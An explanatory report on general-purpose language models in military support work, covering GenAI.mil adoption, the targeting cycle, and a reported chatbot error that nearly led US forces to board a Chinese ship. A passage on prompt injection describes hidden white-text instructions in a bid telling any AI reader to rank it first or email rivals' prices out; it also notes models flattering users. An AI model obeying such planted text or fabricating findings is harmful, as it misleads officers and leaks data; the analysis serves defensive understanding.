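# Risks of general-purpose language models in military support roles

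## What language models do in military support work

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of writing to produce likely continuations of text. ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude all run on language models. These models are general-purpose, meaning that companies sell them for many uses and did not design them for any particular military task. Since 2024, armed forces have given their staff such models for paperwork, supply, translation, intelligence summaries and planning.

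Militaries class these jobs as support, so they don't apply most of the checks that a weapon has to pass. But a summary that one officer requested for background can reach another officer who is deciding whether to attack a target, and who may not know that a model wrote it.

### How a chat model writes

A model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the end, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer, with tokens x₁ to xₙ, is therefore a product of steps:

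P(answer | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given": each token depends on the user's prompt and on every token before it.

Those probabilities come from training. *Army Intelligence* (Comanse, 2025), an article in the US Army's acquisition magazine, describes the usual steps. Developers train the model on as much natural-language text as they can collect from the internet, fine-tune it on narrower material, then have people judge its answers and adjust it towards the ones they prefer. Newer models also write out working before they answer. This helps a good deal with arithmetic and multi-step problems, but the models produce the working through the same token-by-token process.

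That loop has no step for looking up facts. Suppose a clerk asks which day a convoy left, and the papers in the prompt do not give the day. The words "The convoy left on" still have likely continuations, including weekdays. A good model will often reply that the papers give no date, because training made that reply likely too, but sometimes it will print "Tuesday". This is a hallucination, a fluent statement by a model that its sources or the facts do not support. The training text had no record of this convoy's departure, but it held billions of examples of English grammar, so the unsupported sentence reads as smoothly as a true one. Small error rates also add up over a long document. If staff papers each contain 40 factual statements, and each statement independently has a 99% chance of being right, about one paper in three will contain at least one mistake.

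Training on human grades also makes a model more likely to agree with its user, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, thinks senior officers are at particular risk because the people around them already become less honest as they rise (*GenAI.mil*, Small Wars Journal, 2026). A commander who asks a model why a plan will succeed will get a list of reasons and may mistake it for staff work.

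### Retrieval and agents

A model on its own can draw only on its training and what the user pastes in. The New Zealand Defence Force's version of Microsoft's Copilot Chat can also search the public web, but it cannot reach internal files. NZDF (2026) explained that the tool would answer a question about classified matters from public material or assumptions.

Retrieval closes part of that gap. Software splits an organisation's files into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and adds them to the prompt. The model then continues a text that already contains the relevant passages. NATO's chat assistant AIDA does this over hundreds of thousands of files on the alliance's classified network and attaches citations to its answers. Errors are still possible.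 The search can return last year's version of an order, and the model can combine two passages about different units into one false sentence with two genuine citations. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore goes too far in crediting the method with ensuring accuracy. Retrieval does provide a record of where each claim came from, but the record is useful only if someone opens the source.

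An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as file search or email. The model outputs a command, ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the text the model is working from, and the model continues until the task is finished. CamoGPT, the US Army's own chat tool, lets users define such tools themselves, according to its entry on Tradewind AI, a Pentagon marketplace. NATO Allied Command Transformation envisions each staff officer having a team of agents that do research, write briefings and coordinate comments. This would clearly save labour, but if an agent opens the wrong file at its second step, every later step builds on that mistake, and the officer may see only the finished briefing.

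### Four ordinary tasks

Most logistics and administrative work is dull reconciliation of records. An OpenAI official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) suggested that logisticians at combatant commands, the large US headquarters that run operations, could use a chat model to reconcile supply and maintenance updates and draft transport requirements. The model would take a week of conflicting reports, list the mismatches, and draft a request for the officer who books the trucks. If a part number is wrong, someone will probably notice at the loading dock.

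Translation errors are harder to catch. *Move over Chat GPT*, an article in the British Army's magazine *Soldier*, suggests that troops use the Ministry of Defence's Chat-MoD to translate text when they deal with international partners. Suppose a Polish unit sends a message about a bridge's load limit, and a liaison officer passes the model's English translation to the convoy commander. If neither of them reads Polish, they can't compare the translation with the original.

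To prepare an intelligence summary, an analyst gives the model the night's patrol reports, press articles and notes on satellite images, and the model writes a page for the commander's morning briefing. The danger lies mostly in shortening ten pages to one, because qualifiers such as "possibly" and "according to one source" are the easiest words to lose.

Planning staff give the model an order from a higher headquarters, and it produces a list of tasks and limits, plus a few draft courses of action for the commander to choose from. The Army's lessons-learned centre has encouraged this sort of use with guidance on fitting two early chat tools into planning and operations (Pharathikoune, 2025, *Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness through the Integration of CAMO and NIPR GPT*).

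In all four tasks a person receives the output, and militaries usually point to that person as the safeguard. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, weakens that safeguard. An officer who has had forty sound summaries in a row has little reason to open the sources behind the forty-first. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* that the systems are not yet fully reliable and that users may trust them too much.

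### Where the text can enter the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle runs from finding a possible target, through approval and attack, to assessing the damage. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* divides it into six phases, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff teach nearly the same six to American officers. The doctrine also covers non-lethal action, such as cyber operations. It does not cover chat models, so the entry points in the last column are based on the kind of information each phase uses.

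| Phase | What happens | Where support work can enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intent, objectives and guidance | The commander sets objectives and identifies suitable categories of target from those that NATO's council has approved | Planning: digests of higher orders, draft objectives |
| 2. Target development | Analysts identify and describe individual targets; a board validates them | Intelligence summaries and translations, as material for the target file |
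| 3. Capabilities analysis | Staff match targets to weapons or other means and estimate the harm to civilians | Logistics: what is available; summaries: who lives and works nearby |
| 4. Commander's decision | The commander approves a ranked list and assigns forces | Planning: briefing papers that compare options |
| 5. Mission planning and execution | Subordinate commands issue orders and carry them out | Logistics: fuel and transport; translation: messages to partner units |
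| 6. Assessment | Staff measure the effects, track civilian casualties and recommend further action | Summaries and translations of reports from the area |

Phase 2 involves the most writing. The NATO doctrine requires analysts starting work on a target to establish its identification, location, function, significance and description. Intelligence staff then check the accuracy of the supporting material. Validation checks the target against the law and the commander's objectives, and the sources for accuracy and credibility. A careful staff could catch a hallucination through these checks. After phase 4 the approved list is a formal order to engage, so few later readers will go back to the original reports and catch any remaining mistake.

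The full sequence applies to deliberate targeting, which covers known targets and planned attacks. Dynamic targeting covers targets that turn up late or unexpectedly, usually within the current 24 hours. Staff still have to develop and validate an unexpected target, but they have far less time to check where a paragraph came from.

### What makes a role "support"

In this report, a support role is work that informs or sustains operations without itself selecting or attacking a target. *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military* (Stiles and Netessine, 2025) instead divides work by department, separating "enterprise" functions such as finance, recruiting and supply from "mission" functions with a direct link to warfighting, though it acknowledges that the two overlap. That division is useful for budgeting, but risk is better judged by what people do with a model's output.

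A language model is clearly doing support work when it condenses a week of reporting on a port into a short paragraph for a logistics planner who wants to know whether the port has room for relief supplies. The model might write that cargo traffic was normal, the fuel depot on the north quay received three deliveries, and military trucks collected fuel there on two nights.

On Tuesday a targeting analyst finds the paragraph on a shared drive and copies it into a file on the fuel depot, where it helps establish the depot's function and significance. The detail about the trucks matters most, because a depot that serves both townspeople and an army is what NATO calls a dual-use facility, which may or may not be a lawful target. Commanders must decide in good faith, from the information they have, whether the depot is a military objective. If they decide it is, they must still weigh whether an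 attack would be proportionate.

Suppose the original report had read "trucks, possibly military", and the model dropped the "possibly". The error did no harm on Monday, because the planner cared about berths, but on Tuesday the same paragraph is being used as evidence for an attack. Its wording hasn't changed, so nothing prompts anyone to check it again. The validation board can still catch the error if the file shows that a model wrote the summary and lists the reports behind it. If the file gives only the summary and an analyst's name, the board may well not check any further.

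Defining support by use is awkward because nobody knows how software will later be used when they buy it, or even when they run it. The term "decision-support system" has the same problem, since it means software that gathers, ranks or summarises information for a person who makes the decision. Some systems are explicitly designed for this purpose. NATO Allied Command Transformation is developing one that runs around the clock, compares incoming data with a formal model of the alliance's interests, and flags small signs of a coming threat. A chatbot on an office computer also serves as decision support whenever its summary reaches someone with a decision to make.

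### The first military chat tools

Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reported that US intelligence agencies began using a secure Microsoft chatbot in May 2024 and that the Air Force released NIPRGPT, named after the military's unclassified network, in June. A Pentagon study group, Task Force Lima, had by then been at work for most of a year. In *U.S. Department of the Air Force Launches NIPRGPT* (2024), the Air Force Research Laboratory presented the tool as a way to experiment responsibly. Air & Space Forces Magazine counted 80,000 users in the first three months and 700,000 by the end of the experiment.

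The Army started work on CamoGPT in the autumn of 2023 and deployed it the following spring. By August 2025 it had 75,000 users and ran on both the unclassified network and SIPRNet, the network for secret material. Its small team hosted published models from Meta, Google and Mistral rather than training its own. One of its engineers told Comanse that a model built for the Army would do much better with Army acronyms.

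Demand for language models often grew faster than the rules for using them. According to Stiles and Netessine, news broke in early 2025 that Pentagon employees had used the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on military computers, connecting to Chinese servers for days. That April, the Army blocked NIPRGPT from its own networks over security and data concerns. In May, it opened the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, a platform for tasks such as writing press releases and personnel descriptions, and used it to write the launch notice, *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (U.S. Army, 2025).

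The Air Force closed NIPRGPT in December 2025 to make way for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon-wide portal to commercial chat models. Air & Space Forces Magazine calls the portal the only approved platform, which conflicts with the Army's account. An Army spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the workspace offered more than 23 models and that CamoGPT would remain as a place to test agents (*Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out as Pentagon embraces more commercial genAI*, 2026).

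Britain's Chat-MoD drafts emails, summarises text and answers questions. *Soldier* reported that it received 10,000 queries a day while still a trial version. In *Ministry of Defence*, Pollard (2026) told Parliament as a defence minister that officials may also use approved language models to help draft policy and legislation, but remain responsible for the result. It is unclear how often they do so. Drawing on a freedom of information request, Thomas (2026) reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that the ministry keeps no central record of this use and leaves individual staff to verify what the tools produce. The ministry's leaders want to use AI much more, and in *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2026) they promised to bring it into intelligence work and planning, and to seek the most advanced models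 for every level of classification.

*Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian think tank ICDS, reports that adoption is uneven across NATO's European members. NATO's own headquarters have moved faster. SHAPE's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) announced that their version of Maven, a platform that links command systems, can run models from Mistral and Meta and is now cleared for the classified network. An earlier notice of the purchase, *NATO to modernize warfighting capabilities with advanced AI-enabled system*, lists intelligence, planning and targeting among the system's uses.

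## GenAI.mil: a chatbot for paperwork, logistics and administration

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 to about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. At first the portal offered only Google's Gemini for Government. Staff could use it with controlled unclassified information, government material that is sensitive but not secret. Many people found out about the portal from a pop-up on their work computers. *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025) reports that some of them suspected the pop-up was a cybersecurity test.

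Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the Trump administration's title for the defence secretary), then emailed the whole workforce with the instruction that "AI should be in your battle rhythm every single day" (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). Breaking Defense (2026) described posters of Hegseth on the Pentagon's walls with much the same message. By early February, five of the six armed services had made the portal their preferred AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*.

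On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added military versions of ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, which already offered Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three products hold Impact Level 5, the US defence security clearance for cloud services that hold sensitive but unclassified data. Officials had planned to offer Claude too, until a dispute with its maker, Anthropic, over contract limits.

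### How many people use it

The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* announced GenAI.mil's first million users in February 2026. In May, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told senators that it had 1.4 million (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026). By early July it had almost 1.7 million (Kelley, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026). These totals include anyone who has used the portal since launch, even once.

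In June, Michael gave a much higher figure, claiming that 1.5 million people were using AI every day. The number of prompts makes that hard to believe. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users by late May. That is 44 prompts each in five and a half months, or about two a week. If 1.5 million people each typed one prompt a day, they would reach 57 million in 38 days. In September, James Mazol, a deputy to Michael, gave a more plausible estimate, that about 500,000 of the 1.7 million users used it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

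*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published on 24 September, gives the latest figure. Two days earlier, Mazol had said that 1.7 million people had ever used the portal. A weekly count can't exceed the all-time count, so at least one number is wrong or out of date. Mazol's is probably out of date, because officials had been quoting 1.7 million since the summer.

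The starting figure is also doubtful. Michael says the department had 80,000 AI users in December 2025, while Mazol dates the same number to the start of the second Trump administration, almost a year earlier. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported 700,000 users for NIPRGPT alone. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, describes the 80,000 as users of commercial tools, which may explain part of the gap. Growth from NIPRGPT's 700,000 users to 1.5 million is slightly more than a doubling.

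### What people use it for

Most known uses of GenAI.mil are office work. Soldiers and officials interviewed for DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* mentioned using it for awards packages, performance reviews, emails, memos and orders. An infantry corporal had used it to write standard operating procedures for his company, and a reservist had used it to draft 60-day training plans. An Army contracting officer at Fort Hood, Texas, uses it for contract work, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026).

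The suppliers and the Pentagon list more uses, though much of their list describes intended rather than actual use. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) includes contracting materials, internal reports and compliance checklists, and a person familiar with the company's work told Vincent that staff could automate travel forms. *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* (Jamison, 2026) suggests that the Joint Staff's logistics directorate could use ChatGPT to simplify its paperwork and that Northern Command could use it to plan disaster relief. The Pentagon recommends Grok for supply-chain management and for market research before a purchase, according to *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

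The portal is also becoming the way staff look up rules. In June the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) shut down the old version of GAMECHANGER, a search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, and began moving its contents into GenAI.mil. CDAO (2026) announced that Gemini would get the material first. Someone who asks how many days of leave a reservist has earned may now read a model's answer before the regulation, or instead of it.

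Users can also build agents. A clerk might build one that reads a traveller's itinerary, looks up the allowance for each city and fills in the claim. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) reported that staff built 100,000 agents in about two weeks in April. By late June the CDAO had counted hundreds of thousands. In July an Air Force captain taught Pacific Fleet sailors in Hawaii to build agents, according to a photo caption in Nextgov.

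### Reports to Congress and the 200-hour claim

The best-known claim about time savings is that AI will cut the work on a report to Congress from 200 hours to five. Lawmakers required 500 of these reports in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020, according to Rogelberg, who cites the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

The claim comes from a talk that Michael gave on 12 June 2026, transcribed in Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026). Michael was imitating staff as they discovered what the tool could do. One imaginary employee realises that it could write a job description. Another has a yearly report due and thinks of loading all the papers into the model to get a draft in five hours, instead of spending 200 hours of staff time on it. Michael did not name a report or explain who had timed it, or whether the five hours included checking the draft.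 News coverage then repeated his illustration as an actual result.

Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, told a conference in April about a team that had a report due to Congress and too few people to write it. He told them to use GenAI.mil and do their best. About a week later they came back with what they called their best report in five years. Glassman didn't identify the report, and the praise came from the team that produced it.

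In its announcement, the CDAO goes further and says that users have cut many tasks from months to days, again without explaining how it measured this. Glassman told DefenseScoop that there wouldn't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for such gains, and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained by switching from typewriters to word processors. That's fair for the department as a whole, but it's a poor excuse for not measuring the gains on individual reports. A manager can record how long two similar reports took, one with the tool and one without, and have someone who doesn't know which is which count the mistakes.

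Even taken at face value, the saving is modest for an organisation of this size. If all 1,400 reports took 195 fewer hours each, the Pentagon would save 273,000 hours a year, or the work of roughly 135 full-time staff.

Accuracy also matters more than speed here, because Congress uses these reports to check on the department. A model might cite an audit that doesn't exist, which a congressional aide could quickly discover. It might also cite a real audit for a finding the audit doesn't contain, which an aide would notice only by reading the audit. The next year's team may then upload the report as source material, and the new report could support the false finding with a real citation to the Pentagon's own earlier report.

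The team in Glassman's story was short-handed partly because a programme had encouraged staff to resign, and Glassman said the department had lost some very good people. Those people were the most likely to spot a wrong figure in a draft about their own subject.

### Training and first reactions

GenAI.mil launched with almost no training for its users. The troops and officials DefenseScoop interviewed in the week or so after the rollout, most of them anonymously, knew of no formal course or comprehensive guide, only a ban on uploading personal data. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force had decided not to use the tool until someone explained which tasks it was for.

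Others liked it, including a senior Army official who called Gemini one of the better models the service had received, if not the best. The infantry corporal said that it had covered points in his procedures that he hadn't considered, and that his superiors had praised the result. The reservist said the training plans were fine but lacked the Army's doctrinal terms and contained some generic filler. A defence official complained that the portal could do less than NIPRGPT.

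The same official raised a more serious problem, saying that Gemini drew by default on a store of saved web pages, and that users who wanted only their own unit's documents had to know about a setting that turned this off. The official called the default "catastrophic for accuracy". That seems exaggerated for tasks like writing an awards citation, but the concern is reasonable for maintenance procedures, because an outdated manual on the open web can look just like the current one. Google sent DefenseScoop a document about how it selects the material, but did not answer specific questions.

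Training has improved since then. Michael told the Hudson Institute audience that by June, 50,000 people had signed up for an hour-long session with Google and there was a waiting list. Those sign-ups amounted to about one user in thirty. By September, employees could take free live or recorded courses on each of the three products. A Pentagon task force led by two captains also places technical experts in operational units. Collins (2026) wrote in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* that its purpose is to speed up adoption. This gives the experts a reason to find new uses, and perhaps less reason to talk a unit out of a bad idea.

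### What has gone wrong and what could

The problems people have described first-hand are small, including the confusion over the pop-up, the reservist's generic training plans and the default use of web pages. An odder case, apparently unrelated to GenAI.mil, came up at the Hudson Institute on the morning of Michael's talk. Joe Kochan, who runs a consortium of wireless technology companies that work with the Pentagon, complained that a government office had installed a language model for cybersecurity and that it was stripping attachments from emails to him. The senders didn't know the files had gone missing.

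The four risks below are warnings based on how the software works, and the examples are invented. Real cases would be hard for outsiders to spot, because a chatbot's wrong number in a supply request looks like an ordinary clerical mistake.

**Wrong parts and quantities.** A supply clerk uploads three maintenance reports and asks for a single parts request. The reports call for 12, 12 and 6 oil filters, but the first two describe the same trucks, so the right total is 18. The model adds all three and writes 30. A supervisor who checks only the addition will miss the error, and warehouse staff have no reason to question an order for 30 working filters. If the model instead requests 18 filters when the unit needs 30, trucks stay off the road.

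Errors in some paperwork can hurt people even when the paperwork has nothing to do with targeting. Troops asked DefenseScoop whether they should use the model for the risk assessment before a rifle-range exercise or the weather analysis before a drone flight, and who would be to blame if it made an error that nobody caught.

A brigade's travel bookings, cold-weather clothing order, fuel request and leave cancellation notice are each unclassified, but together they can show where the brigade is going and when. Under US classification rules, a collection of unclassified facts can itself be classified. Chat tools make it easy to create such a collection by accident. GenAI.mil keeps chat histories and accepts uploaded files, and ChatGPT and Grok let users group documents into a project. A planner who puts the brigade's paperwork into one project and asks for a timeline may produce a classified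 document on an unclassified network.

Tyler Saltsman, an Army veteran whose company sells AI to the military, told DefenseScoop that people naturally paste in too much context to get a better answer, including planning details and tactics. OpenAI promises that the data will stay inside the government's environment and will not train its public models. This addresses leaks through the supplier, but a spy with a stolen password would still get a planner's whole project, already sorted. According to Rogelberg, the GAO found that federal agencies could expose sensitive information if they adopted AI without better guidance on privacy.

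Prompt injection is text hidden in a document or web page that a model mistakes for an instruction. It works because the model receives the user's request and the uploaded file as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to give the user's words priority, which helps, but no fixed barrier separates instructions from material to read.

Suppose a contracting officer uploads five bids and asks the chatbot to compare them. One bidder has added a line in white text on a white page, telling any AI that reads the file to rank its bid first. The officer can't see the line, but the software extracts it with the rest of the text. If the chatbot follows the instruction, the officer gets a well-argued recommendation for the wrong company.

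With an agent, the damage can go beyond bad advice. If the officer's agent can search a shared drive and send email, the hidden line could be an instruction to find the other bidders' prices and email them to an outside address. A careful builder would give the agent no email tool, or require approval before it sends anything. GenAI.mil now has hundreds of thousands of agents, and many of their builders are clerks and sergeants with perhaps an hour of training. The files they give these agents come from contractors, foreign partners and the web.

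**Uncaught errors.** A rough calculation shows how much depends on the person who reads the output. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones on GenAI.mil. Suppose that 1.7 million users each write one document a week with the tool, that 1% of the documents contain a serious error, and that reviewers catch 90% of those errors. Then:

uncaught errors = documents × error rate × share that reviewers miss = 1,700,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 1,700 a week

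If reviewers catch only half, the result is 8,500 a week. The table also includes a much better model, which makes a serious error in only one document in 500.

| Documents with a serious error | Reviewers catch 90% | Reviewers catch 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,700 uncaught a week | 8,500 uncaught a week |
| 0.2% | 340 uncaught a week | 1,700 uncaught a week |

The better model with careless reviewers lets through as many errors as the worse model with careful ones. This is a realistic danger because automation bias probably grows as mistakes become rarer.

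The calculation leaves out the mistakes that people make without AI. Clerks also get quantities wrong, and if they already make a serious error in 2% of documents, a model that makes one in 1% is an improvement. The Pentagon would need both error rates to know whether GenAI.mil has made its paperwork better or worse.

### The case for moving fast

Hegseth promised in his email that mastering the tool would let the department "outpace our adversaries", and the White House's AI Action Plan calls on the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively. According to Graham, the Pentagon's top AI officer dismissed calls for a slowdown in AI development as "unilateral disarmament". This argument is mainly about fighting power, and faster awards packages seem unlikely to worry a rival. A better argument is that staff could use the hours saved on forms for training or repairs, but the 200-hour story can't establish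 whether they are saving those hours.

Officials also treat the user numbers as evidence that the tool works. Many people do find it useful, since half a million would be unlikely to open it nearly every day only because Hegseth wanted them to. But the department told everyone to use it, and Glassman described the workforce as "pressurized" to do so, so some of the use reflects compliance. The February announcement also cited 100% uptime as proof of reliability, but uptime only measures whether the site is available, and the model can still get the number of filters wrong when it is.

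The best argument for the portal is that staff were already using chatbots. Several people DefenseScoop interviewed had used commercial models for administrative writing, and one official worried about what they had pasted in. An approved tool with isolated data is safer than pasting work into commercial models. This justifies introducing GenAI.mil soon, but not having three million people start before anyone had written them a guide.

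On risk, Michael said that the rules for a web browser also apply to GenAI.mil. Staff could use a browser to search for things the department forbids, he said, so it has policies against that. The comparison works for misuse but not for error, because a browser displays pages that other people wrote, whereas a chat model writes new text that goes out under the user's name.

Michael also pointed out that these users are average employees, not troops in Central Command. That is mostly true for now, and an inflated filter order is many steps away from a decision to use force, but the distance is already shrinking. Collins reports that the task force has worked with the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps, both combat formations, and the Department of War lists planning among the uses of its new version of ChatGPT. Mazol said in September that the department will also put the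 most advanced models on its secret and top-secret networks.

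## The false intelligence report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report identified its cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The identification came from a chatbot and was wrong. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed people familiar with it.

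The analyst used the chatbot for support work, to find out what a ship had on board, but there was only one document between the chatbot's answer and a boarding party.

### From the manifest to the aircraft

The analyst worked for Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters for American special forces in that region. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which quotes CNN at length, the analyst asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, or cargo list. *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026) instead describes a question about intelligence reporting on the manifest, in which case the analyst may have seen only other people's descriptions of it. Either way, the obvious check was to compare the chatbot's answer with the manifest entry. It is not publicly known whether the analyst tried to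 do so.

The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, which is mostly intercepted communications, and drew a conclusion about the cargo. This can go wrong even if every source is sound. As a hypothetical example, suppose the manifest lists vacuum pumps. Some vacuum pumps are on export-control lists because uranium enrichment plants use them. An intercept records someone at the shipping firm discussing a delivery to a company under sanctions. All three facts are true, but the ship may still be carrying pumps for a food factory. A model given these facts and asked what the ship is carrying can easily answer "enrichment components". A specialist in nuclear procurement, such as those the US government employs at the Department of Energy's laboratories, would probably catch the mistake by asking what size the pumps were.

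The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report. Writing a report by hand is tedious, but it serves as a check because the writer has to find support for each sentence. The analyst skipped much of that work. Intelligence offices normally have a second person review a report before release. If someone reviewed this one, they either didn't ask where the identification came from or accepted the answer.

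The report went up the chain of command and circulated widely. Any recipient could have asked for the underlying material, but recipients of a widely circulated report tend not to, because each office assumes an earlier one has checked it. Wide circulation can also produce circular reporting, in which one claim arrives by several routes and seems to come from several sources.

The military then planned to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already flying when officials examined the report more closely. They learned that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the operation. This final review was the only check known to have worked.

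### The rules on analysis and sourcing

The United States had rules against this kind of mistake long before chatbots. After the intelligence failures over the 11 September attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, Congress required common standards for analysis. The current version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, from 2015, sets out nine standards. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods. They must also explain how uncertain they are, separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements, and consider alternative explanations. The other standards cover matters such as clear argument, accuracy and relevance to the reader.

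Directive 206, from the same year, requires analytic products to cite their sources so that readers can trace them. The products must also describe anything that affects a source's credibility, such as its access to the information or a motive to mislead. Analysts can also summarize how strong the sourcing is overall and where it is weak.

Neither directive mentioned language models in 2015, but both still apply to their use. Directive 203 requires analysts to describe their methods, which would include any use of a chatbot to identify the cargo. The rule on separating information from judgement also applies. "The manifest lists pumps" is information, and "the ship is carrying nuclear components" is a judgement, even if a model made it. Under Directive 206, the analyst should have cited the intercepts and the public material directly, rather than the chatbot's answer.

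It is less clear that the directives formally applied. They bind the intelligence agencies, and Special Operations Command Pacific is a military headquarters. Military intelligence staff generally learn the same standards, however. Directive 206 also covers finished analysis rather than raw reports, which pass on what a source provided with little interpretation. "A standard intelligence report" could mean either kind. A chatbot's conclusion in the format of a raw report would be especially misleading, because readers would mistake an inference for an observation.

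### What the standard format hid

An officer reading an answer in a chat window can see that a chatbot wrote it. In a standard report, the same sentence typically appears below a classification marking and the name of a command, in the flat style that intelligence staff learn to trust. They have good reason to trust it, because for decades a properly formatted report meant that a trained person had spent hours on it. A model can now produce the same format in seconds without anyone doing that work.

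Probability words have the same problem. Directive 203 defines "likely" as a 55% to 80% chance and "very likely" as 80% to 95%. An analyst who writes "very likely" is supposed to have weighed the evidence and estimated a probability in that range, but a language model may write it because the phrase is common at that point in such reports. The implied probability may then be meaningless, and a commander reading the report has no way to tell.

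The episode also shows how a document loses its provenance, the record of where each claim came from and how it was produced. The chatbot first merged several sources into one conclusion, so a reader could no longer see which source supported which part. The second use of AI then separated the conclusion from the conversation that had produced it. The people planning the boarding apparently didn't know that a model had been involved. They would have known if the report had included one more line: "A language model identified this cargo from intercepts and public sources; the analyst has not compared it with the manifest." With that warning, they would very likely have called to check before launching aircraft.

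The chat log is the best record of how such a finding came about, if someone keeps it. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, reports that the National Archives wants agencies to keep records of AI use and results when they rely on them to make decisions. The agencies themselves judge when they have done so. An analyst asking a quick question may see the chat as a personal aid, and it becomes a record of a military decision only later, when someone else acts on the answer.

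### Why a second pass by a model is not an independent check

AI handled the finding twice, which a busy reader might mistake for two stages of review. As with the paperwork on GenAI.mil, the value of a second stage depends on the share of errors it misses. Suppose the first answer is wrong 5% of the time. If a colleague checks it against the manifest and misses one error in five, 1% of findings will still be wrong. A model that only formats the finding is given the conclusion as fact, without the manifest, so it will miss nearly every error and almost 5% of findings will still be wrong.

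A model can usefully check a report if someone gives it the original documents and asks which claims they don't support. Current models are good at this, and it would have been sensible to try here. It still isn't equivalent to a check by a second person, because models learn from similar data and tend to make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models and found that, on one set of tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Using the same model twice presumably increases the overlap. Even two unrelated models could report the same false cargo if both relied on the same misleading intercept.

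### How firm the account is

All four of CNN's sources described plans to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two, along with a third source, said aircraft were in the air. The report's best-known description, that it was "entirely false" but "almost started a war", comes from one person. That person may be right, but a boarding could also have ended with an embarrassing search and a Chinese protest.

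CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that the destination is also unknown. This makes it hard to say how bad the chatbot's mistake was. Confusing one industrial pump with another would be a poor inference that a tired analyst could also make, but reporting a cargo of furniture as centrifuge parts would be a much stranger failure and would suggest a different remedy.

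The chatbot is also unidentified and may have been a commercial product or a government tool. The distinction matters for security, although a former senior official told CNN that it means little because the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If the analyst used a model on a classified network, it may have been an approved system used as intended. Pasting the intercepts into a public chatbot would have been a serious breach in itself. Approved access was possible by then, since the Army's CamoGPT already ran on the secret network. On 1 May the Pentagon also announced agreements with companies including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX to put commercial models on classified networks, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026). No public information links any of these companies to the report about the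 ship.

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific declined to comment to CNN. After the story came out, a defence official neither confirmed nor denied it, telling Ornedo that the military assesses hundreds of potential threats a day and does not discuss specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning. The outline is probably true, because four sources gave consistent accounts and the military has not denied them, though the details could still change.

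### How well models do analysts' work

A single episode can't show how often this happens. The useful evidence on frequency comes from testing models on analysis and summaries, and from testing the people who use them.

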